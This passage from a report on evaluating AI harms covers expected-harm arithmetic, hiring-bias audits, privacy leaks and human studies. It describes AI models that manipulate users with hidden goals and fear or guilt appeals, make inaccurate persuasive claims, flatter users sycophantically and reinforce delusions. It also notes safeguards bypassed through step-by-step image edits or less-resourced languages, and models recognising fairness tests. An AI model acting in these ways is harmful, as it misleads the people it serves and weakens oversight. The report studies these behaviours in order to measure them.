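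Evaluators can account for interactions between channels by marking each point where the loss in one becomes the source of another. A privacy test, for example, could check whether the leaked details are enough to pass a bank's security questions. Mapping the channels this way also prevents double counting. If a lonely man becomes attached to a chatbot that then talks him out of his savings, the case involves dependence, manipulation and fraud, but the lost savings count as a single loss.

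### Who bears the harm

The person harmed by an AI system is often not the one who chose it. A woman whose colleague makes a sexual deepfake of her neither bought the system nor agreed to its use. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure, because companies have less reason to prevent harm that falls on others. Companies also have little reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly, delayed or hard to trace. A survey of customers would miss victims who aren't customers, and incident reports would miss some of them too, because people are often too embarrassed to report fraud or fear further harm.

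The UN panel finds that many AI harms fall disproportionately on people who are already disadvantaged. One reason is that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has rendered intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides, an error that testing only in English would miss.

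The same system can also do more damage where institutions are weaker. In the United Nations press release on the panel's report, UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill says AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data, while elsewhere the same technology can displace workers and widen inequality. A study that finds little harm in a country with generous unemployment insurance is therefore weak evidence that the system would do little harm in a country without it.

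### Calculating expected harm

For channels in which separate failures harm separate people, an evaluator can estimate the total with a simple formula:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm × severity

Published methods multiply similar terms. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often something triggers a chain of events by the probability that the whole chain occurs and by the size of the resulting harm. Murray and Papadatos, of SaferAI, also co-wrote the papers by Touzet, Jackson, Ziosi and their colleagues, so the agreement between these works isn't independent support for the approach.

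AI systems have more than a billion weekly users. Suppose these users hold five billion conversations a week, and one conversation in 100,000 contains a dangerous failure. That would be 50,000 failures a week. If one failure in 500 led to a loss, and the average loss were £1,000, 100 people would lose a total of £100,000 each week.

Now suppose an evaluator tests the system with 10,000 prompts before release. With a failure rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent prompts all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the failure rate is one in 100,000, the test has about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

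A clean result still limits how high the rate could plausibly be. The conventional 95% limit is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a limit of roughly 3/*n*, or three in 10,000 for this test. At that rate, five billion weekly conversations would contain 1.5 million failures, 30 times as many as in the example. A clean result therefore can't rule out 3,000 victims and £3 million in losses every week. The test would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure at the true rate.

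This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) explains that tests before release miss failures because users may ask different questions than testers do and, even if they don't, ask far more of them. The paper proposes a way to forecast failures at full scale from far fewer queries.

A model can also answer the same prompt safely once and dangerously the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates were near zero with few attempts per prompt and levelled off only after a moderate number of repetitions. In the first phase of the experiments, about 5.5% of responses were failures even at a setting meant to minimise randomness. These figures come from a safety test and can't be applied to everyday conversations, but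 they are a good reason to test each prompt more than once.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate to get the expected number of failures, using three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds cases in which the model should have refused but didn't, and the broadest also includes gibberish. Anyone comparing two products should check that both tests used the same definition.

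An average failure rate can hide a much higher one for a small group. Suppose that 1% of the five billion conversations are in a language in which the model fails once in 2,000. Those 50 million conversations contain 25,000 failures, half of the weekly total, and users of that language face about 100 times the failure rate of everyone else. A test whose 10,000 prompts matched the mix of languages in use would include only 100 in that language and would probably find no failures. If the evaluator instead wrote all 10,000 prompts in that language, the model would fail on about five.

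The last two factors in the formula have to come from studies of users and records of their losses. Severity also needs a unit. Deaths and pounds can't sensibly be added together, so it is better to report them separately. The relevant figure is often the additional harm compared with a world without the system, so Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline. In the British medical trial, for example, people who used no chatbot also made many mistakes.

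Murray and colleagues also give each factor a range instead of a single value, and run simulations that draw from these ranges many times. This shows where more research would help most. If the failure rate is uncertain by a factor of three but the chance that a failure causes harm is uncertain by a factor of 100, testing another 100,000 prompts would add little, and the money would be better spent on a study with users.

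### Where the formula breaks down

The formula requires something that counts as a failure, but some harms occur without one. An AI system that handles every insurance claim correctly has a failure rate of zero, but the clerks who used to handle the claims may still lose their jobs. Similarly, a company can gain market power and raise its prices because its model is good. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method applies to diffuse risks such as disruption of the labour market.

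The formula handles cumulative harms poorly because it counts every use equally. It gives the same result whether a thousand students each have AI write one essay or one student has it write a thousand, even though the thousand students will probably each lose very little and the one student may never learn to write. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers lack methods for measuring how small losses of autonomy add up across a society.

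The formula can also mislead when failures are connected. If 1,000 lenders each have a 1% chance per year that their AI model badly misjudges borrowers, the expected number of failures is ten a year. If the lenders use separate models that fail independently, roughly ten get into trouble in a typical year, and the others can take over their customers. If they all use the same model, none fail in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the remaining year. The average is still ten a year, but the second case could bring down a financial system, so the severity of each failure depends on how many others happen at the same time.

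Criminals' attempts are also connected because criminals learn from earlier ones. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends 100 phishing messages that fail, then uses those failures to improve the next one. An evaluator who treats every attempt as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

For diffuse and cumulative harms, it is usually better to start from the people affected than from the system's failures. The evaluator multiplies the number of people exposed by the average change in their situation relative to what would have happened without AI. In an invented example, if two million junior office workers each earn £300 a year less than they otherwise would, the loss is £600 million a year, even if no system ever made a mistake. The £300 would be hard to establish, because wages change for many reasons and the evaluator would need a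 comparable group that AI had not affected. The evaluator also needs to know how the loss is distributed, because a government would respond very differently if 20,000 people each lost £30,000 than if two million each lost £300.

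## Testing outputs for discrimination, abusive content and leaks of personal data

In some channels of harm, most of the damage comes from the output itself, such as an unfair rejection or a fake nude image. An evaluator can investigate these channels with an *output test*, a capability test that gives a system chosen inputs and scores what it produces.

### From a harm to a number

Suppose a recruitment agency wants to know whether its CV-screening tool treats Black and white applicants differently. The test could go like this:

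1. Define the harm: the tool rejects a Black applicant whom it would have passed if the applicant were white.
2. Choose the cases: the agency takes 500 CVs for jobs it actually fills and gives each one a Black-sounding and then a white-sounding name.
3. Run repeated trials: each version goes through the tool several times, because the tool may not give the same answer twice.
4. Score the outputs: here, pass or reject.
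5. Compare the groups: the agency subtracts one pass rate from the other.
6. Report the uncertainty: the agency gives the range of gaps that would be consistent with its results.

Testing 500 different CVs can show whether a gap holds across jobs and applicants, while sending one CV through the tool 500 times only shows how much the tool's output varies for that CV.

### Who grades the answers

An output that is only a pass or a rejection is easy to score. But if a chatbot writes three paragraphs about finding a stranger's address, a grader has to judge whether the answer would help a stalker. Evaluators can pay people to grade such answers or use another model, which is much cheaper.

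*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compares grading by people with grading by a model. In a joint exercise, government bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two models in ten languages with prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. People and a third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable. The grading model's judgements differed from the people's on more than 5% of answers in six languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, they differed because the model accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. For example, it accepted a reply that explained how to prepare another person's hair for a DNA test.

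Human graders make mistakes too, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Graders also need to know local law. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was useless for the Canadian team that handled Cantonese, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

Agreement between graders can look better than it is. If two graders each label 90% of answers safe at random, they will agree on 82% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

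kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these graders agreed on 90% of answers, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares how often models refuse harmful requests in English and Somali. It reports both raw agreement and kappa for its grading model, based on a native speaker's spot check.

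Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and a grading model catches 80 of them but flags 2% of the safe answers. It will flag 80 + 198 = 278 answers, nearly three times the true number, and most of them will be harmless. A grader that is worse at Somali than at English can also make a gap between the languages appear in the results when none exists, or hide a real one. People should therefore check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers in every language or group that the test compares.

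### Changing only the name

The recruitment agency's test is a *paired test*, which compares two cases that differ only in a marker of group membership, usually a name. Economists have long used this method on employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to 14 language models. They created four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real American job advertisements. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model played a hiring manager and decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview.

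GPT-3.5, from 2023, treated both applicants alike in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap.

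Only the pairs with different answers carry information about the gap, so *McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain the split of 953 to 443. It divides (|953 − 443| − 1)² by 953 + 443, which gives about 186. If names made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time. Because the four pairs for each advertisement are not independent, Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points for the gap.

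Testing many models makes false alarms more likely. If 14 models were all unbiased and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look biased at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. A common remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. After this correction, two of the nine gaps in favour of Black names were no longer significant.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found even less bias in five recent models. The researchers sent the models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, asking them to rate one case, make a yes-or-no decision or rank four cases. None of the 36 planned group comparisons was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, the shortlisting gap was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

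Finding no bias means little unless the test could have detected it, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in some of the results. Their analysis measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. They also caught their own mistake in an extra test, where applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than those with white names. The two sets of names had appeared on different applications, and when they compared the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

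### The impact ratio and New York City's audits

An *impact ratio* is a group's pass rate divided by the pass rate of the most successful group. It is usually calculated from real applicants' results, whereas a paired test uses invented applicants. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit must give impact ratios by race, by sex and for combinations of the two.

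Suppose a tool passes 60 of 200 applicants in one group (30%) and 45 of 250 in another (18%). The impact ratio for the second group is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

The gap between the pass rates is 12 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 250), or about 4 points, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about 4 to 20 points. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the pass rates differ. A similar calculation for their ratio gives an interval of about 0.43 to 0.84. Because this interval extends above 0.8, the auditor can be less confident that the true ratio is below 0.8.

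The impact ratio cannot show why the rates differ. Fewer applicants in the second group may have had the required experience, or the tool may have penalised that group for something irrelevant to the job. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove fairness, because equal pass rates can hide discrimination against a better-qualified group. An employer who gets a ratio of 0.6 should next compare applicants with similar qualifications and run a paired test.

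The ratio can also make a large difference look small. If a tool passes 90% of men and 75% of women, the ratio is 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the tool rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

Few employers seem to publish the audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it applies to them. For instance, a tool may fall outside the law if the employer gives another criterion more weight. The law sets no pass mark, but employers have a reason not to publish bad results, which could help someone sue under other discrimination laws.

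In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Some pooled data from several employers, so readers couldn't tell how the tool had worked at any one employer.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which can reverse the result. Suppose 100 more people applied in the example above, all from the second group, but didn't state their group. If the tool rejected them all, the group's true pass rate would be 45 of 350, or 13%, and the ratio would be 0.43. If it passed them all, the rate would be 145 of 350, or 41%, which is higher than the first group's. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing,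 and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, 28% were below 0.8.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city department responsible for the law had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the review's recommendations.

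The four-fifths rule is losing official support. The US Justice Department has concluded that the federal guidelines on unequal hiring outcomes are unconstitutional, and the agency that issued them has moved to withdraw them. But the underlying statute remains in force, the National Law Review notes, so applicants can still sue over such outcomes. Software makers face lawsuits too. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the hiring software company Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

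### Does bias depend too much on context to test?

Some critics argue that testing a general model for bias is pointless because the results depend on context. There is good evidence that the results do depend on context. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes Tonneau and colleagues' study of 14.8 million prompts, in which both the size and the direction of the measured bias changed with the cue that signalled a person's group. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, appearing first on the list helped candidates by 0.09 standard deviations. The largest effect of any demographic group was 0.05, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

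Models can also recognise a bias test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models sets of identical applications and asked what the request was for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models had ranked every such set as a tie. But they also ranked applications as tied when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence that the models were concealing a racial preference.

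No test can therefore show that a general model is free of bias in every use, but a test can reveal bias. An employer who knew about the gap in GPT-3.5 would have had good reason not to screen applicants with it, even without knowing how the model would handle the company's own forms.

The employer also knows most of the relevant context, because it chooses the job description, the form and the instructions to the model. It can run a paired test on that set-up, shuffle the order of the candidates, and hide the pairs among applications of varying quality. It has to repeat the test when the model or the instructions change. Developers' general tests can help buyers make an initial choice of model, but developers now publish fewer of them, so buyers have more reason to run their own.

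### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

Evaluators test for abusive content mainly by checking whether a system refuses to produce it. They make the kinds of requests an abuser might make, vary the wording, and count how often the safeguards fail. To test for sexual deepfakes, they can use photographs of adults who have agreed to take part. They should also spread some requests over several steps, because a system that refuses to undress someone in a photograph might still do it through a series of small edits. Good results for a mainstream product are no evidence about "nudification" apps, which the European Union banned in December 2026, or about downloadable models whose users can remove the safeguards.

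A system could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the test also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a woman asking how to get a fake nude image of herself taken down.

Testing for child sexual abuse material is much more restricted. In many countries it is a crime to make or possess such images even if a computer generated them, and a wish to improve safety may be no defence. Evaluators therefore can't try to produce the images to see how often they succeed. With legal advice, they may be able to check whether a filter blocks requests before the system generates anything. An authorised child-protection organisation can also compare training data with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. These checks can find faults in particular safeguards, but they can't show what a model would produce if someone got past the safeguards. Evaluators would normally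 use red teaming to find that out, but it is the method that the law restricts most.

### Safeguards in other languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) investigates why safeguards often work less well in languages with little training data. The models tested often answered harmful requests in these languages, as well as harmless ones. The researchers could also detect from the models' internal activity that a request was harmful, even in languages where the models seldom refused. So a general failure to understand the language doesn't explain why the safeguards work less well.

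Vij and colleagues found that, on average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Overall, every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. But on prompts designed to bypass safeguards, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese and Korean are widely spoken, so a test that adds only rare languages would miss part of the problem.

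English was not always the safest language. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. With at most 148 privacy prompts per language, the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. Both models are now old, and the main results come from a single run per language.

Translating an English test word for word isn't enough. An English name in a Telugu prompt, for example, creates a mix of languages that few real users would write. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each language and culture.

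### Leaks from training data

Language models can memorise personal details from their training data and reproduce them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-J-6B, an older open model, by giving it a blank email header 5,000 times. Over three runs, its replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence in its training data. Checking the replies against that data was essential because models readily invent addresses that look real.

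*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) defines three forms of memorisation, including verbatim and associative. In *verbatim memorisation*, a model reproduces a detail when given the exact words that came before it in the training data. In *associative memorisation*, it does so when given related information, such as the person's name. A stalker is more likely to start with a name than with the exact training text, so testing for associative memorisation is closer to the real threat.

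Such a test can overstate memorisation, because a model may guess someone's email address from their name and employer. Evaluators can estimate how often this happens by including similar people who were not in the training data. If the model gives the right address for 60 of 1,000 people in the data and 45 of 1,000 people outside it, memorisation probably accounts for about 15 of the 60.

Counting only exact matches, by contrast, misses some leaks. A model that changes two words of a medical record still exposes the patient. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) warns that missing such imperfect copies can give an "illusion of no extractable memory".

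Testing a small version of a model, with only one attempt to extract each person's data, could badly underestimate how much the full product leaks. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that models memorise more when they are larger and when a text appears more often in the training data. It adds that most tests query a model only once per item, which may not reflect real use.

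Outsiders can rarely run the full test because most developers keep their training data secret. A developer can check outputs against its own data, or plant invented personal records before training and see whether the system reproduces them. Even then, the test covers only leaks from training data. A system may also reveal information from files it can open, or work out where someone lives from clues in a conversation. Users also volunteer a great deal of personal information.

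## Testing what AI systems do to the people who use them

Output tests assess only a system's answers. Manipulation, dependence, bad advice and loss of skill depend on how those answers affect people, so evaluators need human-interaction studies to measure these risks. The most reliable kind is a randomised experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to use the system or not.

### Designing the experiment

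Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether an AI companion app makes lonely pensioners see their friends less. If it compares users with non-users, it will probably find that users have fewer visitors, because people with few visitors have more reason to download the app. Random assignment solves this problem. If a lottery decides who gets the app and enough people take part, the two groups will be alike on average in age, health and number of friends, so a large difference between them later is probably due to the app.

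The ministry also has to decide what the comparison group does, and this determines what the study can show.

| What the comparison group does | Question the study answers |
|---|---|
| Whatever they would normally do | Does the system leave people better or worse off than they are now? |
| Has a neutral chat with an AI system | Does a persuasive conversation change people's minds? |
| Reads similar arguments as plain text | Does a conversation persuade people more than reading does? |
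| Uses another version of the system | Which version is riskier? |

The study should measure the loss as directly as possible. A diary of visits is better evidence of isolation than a rating of the app, which may be high because the user has stopped seeing anyone else. The ministry should also *preregister* the study, which means publishing the outcomes it will measure and the analysis plan before collecting data. Otherwise, researchers could measure many outcomes and report only the one that looked significant by chance.

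A study has to run for as long as the harm takes to appear. Ten minutes may be enough to change an opinion, but a habit takes weeks or months to form. People drop out of long studies, and if the loneliest participants leave one group more often than the other, the groups are no longer comparable.

Smaller effects take more participants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, each group needs about 16 × σ² / δ² people, where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, detecting an 8-point difference takes about 160 people per group, and detecting a 2-point difference takes 2,500. Measuring everyone beforehand reduces the number needed. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, the 2,500 falls by 0.8², or 64%,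 to 900.

Studies in schools often assign whole classes rather than individual pupils, and these studies need more participants because classmates resemble each other. With 40 classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' results, 1,000 pupils provide as much information as about 294 independent pupils (1,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.1)).

Before a study of an AI system's effects on users can start, an ethics committee has to approve it. Participants must give informed consent, and researchers can't expose them to serious harm to find out whether the system causes it. Many experiments therefore use invented illnesses and small sums of money, which protects participants but makes the results harder to apply to real life.

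### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. Their agreement shifted by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift agreement by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

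Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point, much less than telling the model to use facts and evidence. Models given that instruction were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, though their claims were often wrong. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others. But telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

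The researchers also paired a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a second model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Tests of persuasion therefore can't be limited to the largest models.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an overlapping team (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to prepare, but the models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. The models lost this advantage when the researchers limited them to human speed and length, so that they sent about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words immediately. A developer could set similar limits on political conversations, but this would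 make the models less useful to people who want a full answer.

In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The extra generosity had also disappeared four and a half months later, when participants made a new decision about donating.

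### Manipulation

Persuading someone with good evidence does them no wrong, so a study of manipulation has to examine both whether and how a system persuades people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases. The Google DeepMind team tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

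Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked with a model that had the hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. The third group read one-sided arguments on cards. Participants could then act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, and the researchers told everyone this at the end.

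In the policy experiments, 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of responses from the model told not to deceive. But the model told to manipulate was usually no better at changing what people believed or did, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. A capability test that counts manipulative tactics would therefore be a poor measure of how many people a system sways, though the tactics may be objectionable in themselves.

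The model beat the cards most clearly on investments and least clearly on health, where the version told not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. If a system fails to manipulate Americans about supplements, evaluators can't assume it will also fail to manipulate Indians about their savings.

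The comparison group read cards that also made one-sided arguments, so a result of "no difference" means only that the model was about as persuasive as the cards. The stakes were tiny too, because no ethics committee would let researchers cause the significant harm that the European Union's ban on manipulative AI refers to.

### From the laboratory to an election

Experiments measure how much a conversation changes the minds of people who agree to have one. To estimate the effect on an election, an evaluator also needs to know how many voters would have such a conversation and how much of the effect would last. Suppose a campaign persuades 5% of voters to talk to its chatbot, and their agreement with the campaign is still 1.9 points higher on election day. Average agreement in the electorate would rise by less than 0.1 points, and a rival's chatbot might cancel out some of that.

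Both of Hackenburg's teams doubt that many people would hold long political conversations with AI unless someone paid them to. But a general chatbot that many voters already consult about politics wouldn't need to recruit users, and repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect. In the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could influence political contests by choosing which positions their models will argue for. This seems more likely to have large effects than a campaign's own chatbot, but nobody has yet shown that it changed an election result.

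Researchers can count the AI-made political ads in an election, such as the US midterms of November 2026, and add up what campaigns spent on them, but neither figure measures whether the ads changed anyone's vote.

Spending is only a rough guide to how many people saw the ads. Campaigns might also have spent much of the money on conventional ads if AI hadn't been available. "AI-made" can mean footage that replaces stock video, which probably makes little difference to voters, or a deepfake of a candidate, which might make a big difference. To measure the ads' effect, researchers could randomly show some households an AI-made ad and others a conventional ad with the same message, then survey both groups and check public records of who voted. If they also included households that saw neither ad, they could separate the effect of using AI from the effect of advertising.

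### Companionship and dependence

Emotional dependence develops slowly, so experiments on it need to run longer than political experiments, which can finish in an afternoon. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

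On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Because everyone used a chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes. Participants who talked to it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, and a man whose marriage broke down during the study might have both become lonelier and talked more because of the breakdown.

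People who talked to the AI were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after the researchers adjusted for daily use. This adjustment weakens the comparison because the voices led people to use the AI for longer. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day may therefore have been unusually attached, while someone who talked for ten minutes was closer to average.

Participants also used the chatbot very little. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, reports that they averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and received $100 for completing the study. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how an AI companion affects a teenager who spends every evening with it.

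Another experiment varied how much the AI tried to form a relationship with its user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that people felt about 2.5 points more positive with an AI that sought a relationship than with one that avoided it. This benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and participants' psychosocial health did not improve. A single-session study might have made the relationship-seeking version look better for its users.

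*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, partly because users had less contact with other people. However, the study was observational, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The analysis corrected for this dropout statistically, but any correction relies on assumptions about the 743 people who didn't return.

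Whether AI companions relieve loneliness also depends on what they are compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that they reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. But in another study, texting another person every day helped more than texting an AI companion, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

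This evidence suggests that companions can comfort people for a while, but it doesn't establish whether heavy use makes them lonelier. Researchers could test this by paying randomly chosen heavy users to stop for two months and comparing them with heavy users who continue. Ethics committees may accept this more readily than a trial that asks people to start heavy use, though the researchers would have to watch for distress among those who stop.

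### Flattery

An AI system is *sycophantic* when it tells users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who consulted a sycophantic model about a conflict were less willing to repair it than people who consulted a more balanced model. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the difference. The experiments measured what people intended to do, so they don't show whether sycophancy damaged any relationships.

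Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use it again. A company that judges its product by ratings or repeat visits could therefore make this problem worse while believing it is improving the advice.

### Mental health crises and missing base rates

The UN panel reported deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs, but these experiments can't show how often chatbots cause such crises. Transcripts can't show this either, even when one records a chatbot encouraging a man's delusion, because some users would have become ill anyway. To estimate how many crises chatbots add, researchers need the *base rate*, the number that would occur without chatbots.

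Suppose that one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be 100,000 people, and many of them would have talked to a chatbot shortly before. If chatbots doubled the risk for a vulnerable 1% of users, those ten million people would have 2,000 episodes a year instead of 1,000. The total would rise by only 1%, which health statistics would probably miss.

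A trial would not solve the problem. Even if chatbots doubled the risk for everyone, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and they couldn't ethically let the episodes happen. Usage logs can show how many people express distress, but they don't include non-users for comparison.

A *case-control study* is more practical. Researchers would find people who had recently had a first episode, match them with similar people who had not, and compare how both groups had used chatbots in the months before. They would need to date the first symptoms carefully, because someone who is becoming ill may sleep badly and so talk to a chatbot all night.

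Reported crises are weak evidence of how common the harm is. A developer doesn't need to know the rate before stopping a chatbot from agreeing that a user's family is poisoning him, but governments need the rate to decide how much to spend on the problem and to find out whether a safeguard has worked.

### Medical advice

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using a chatbot named a relevant condition only about a third as often as the chatbots did alone, so a capability test would have greatly overstated how much the chatbots helped. Exam questions on the same conditions were just as misleading, since in several cases a model scored over 80% on them while fewer than 20% of its users gave correct answers.

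The researchers also had a language model play the patient, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results on each case were unrelated to those of real users. They also varied far less than real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. The advice given to real people also varied far more. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

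Capability tests can also underestimate how well a system works for its users. In 4 of the 30 combinations, people using a model chose the right course of action at least as often as the model answered the matching exam questions correctly. Some users noticed a chatbot's mistake and steered the conversation away from it, which cannot happen in a test without users.

The design of a test can also exaggerate the danger. The 52% failure rate for emergencies in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* came from only four cases, each in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* tested other models on an asthma emergency. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct letter in none of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it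 could answer in its own words.

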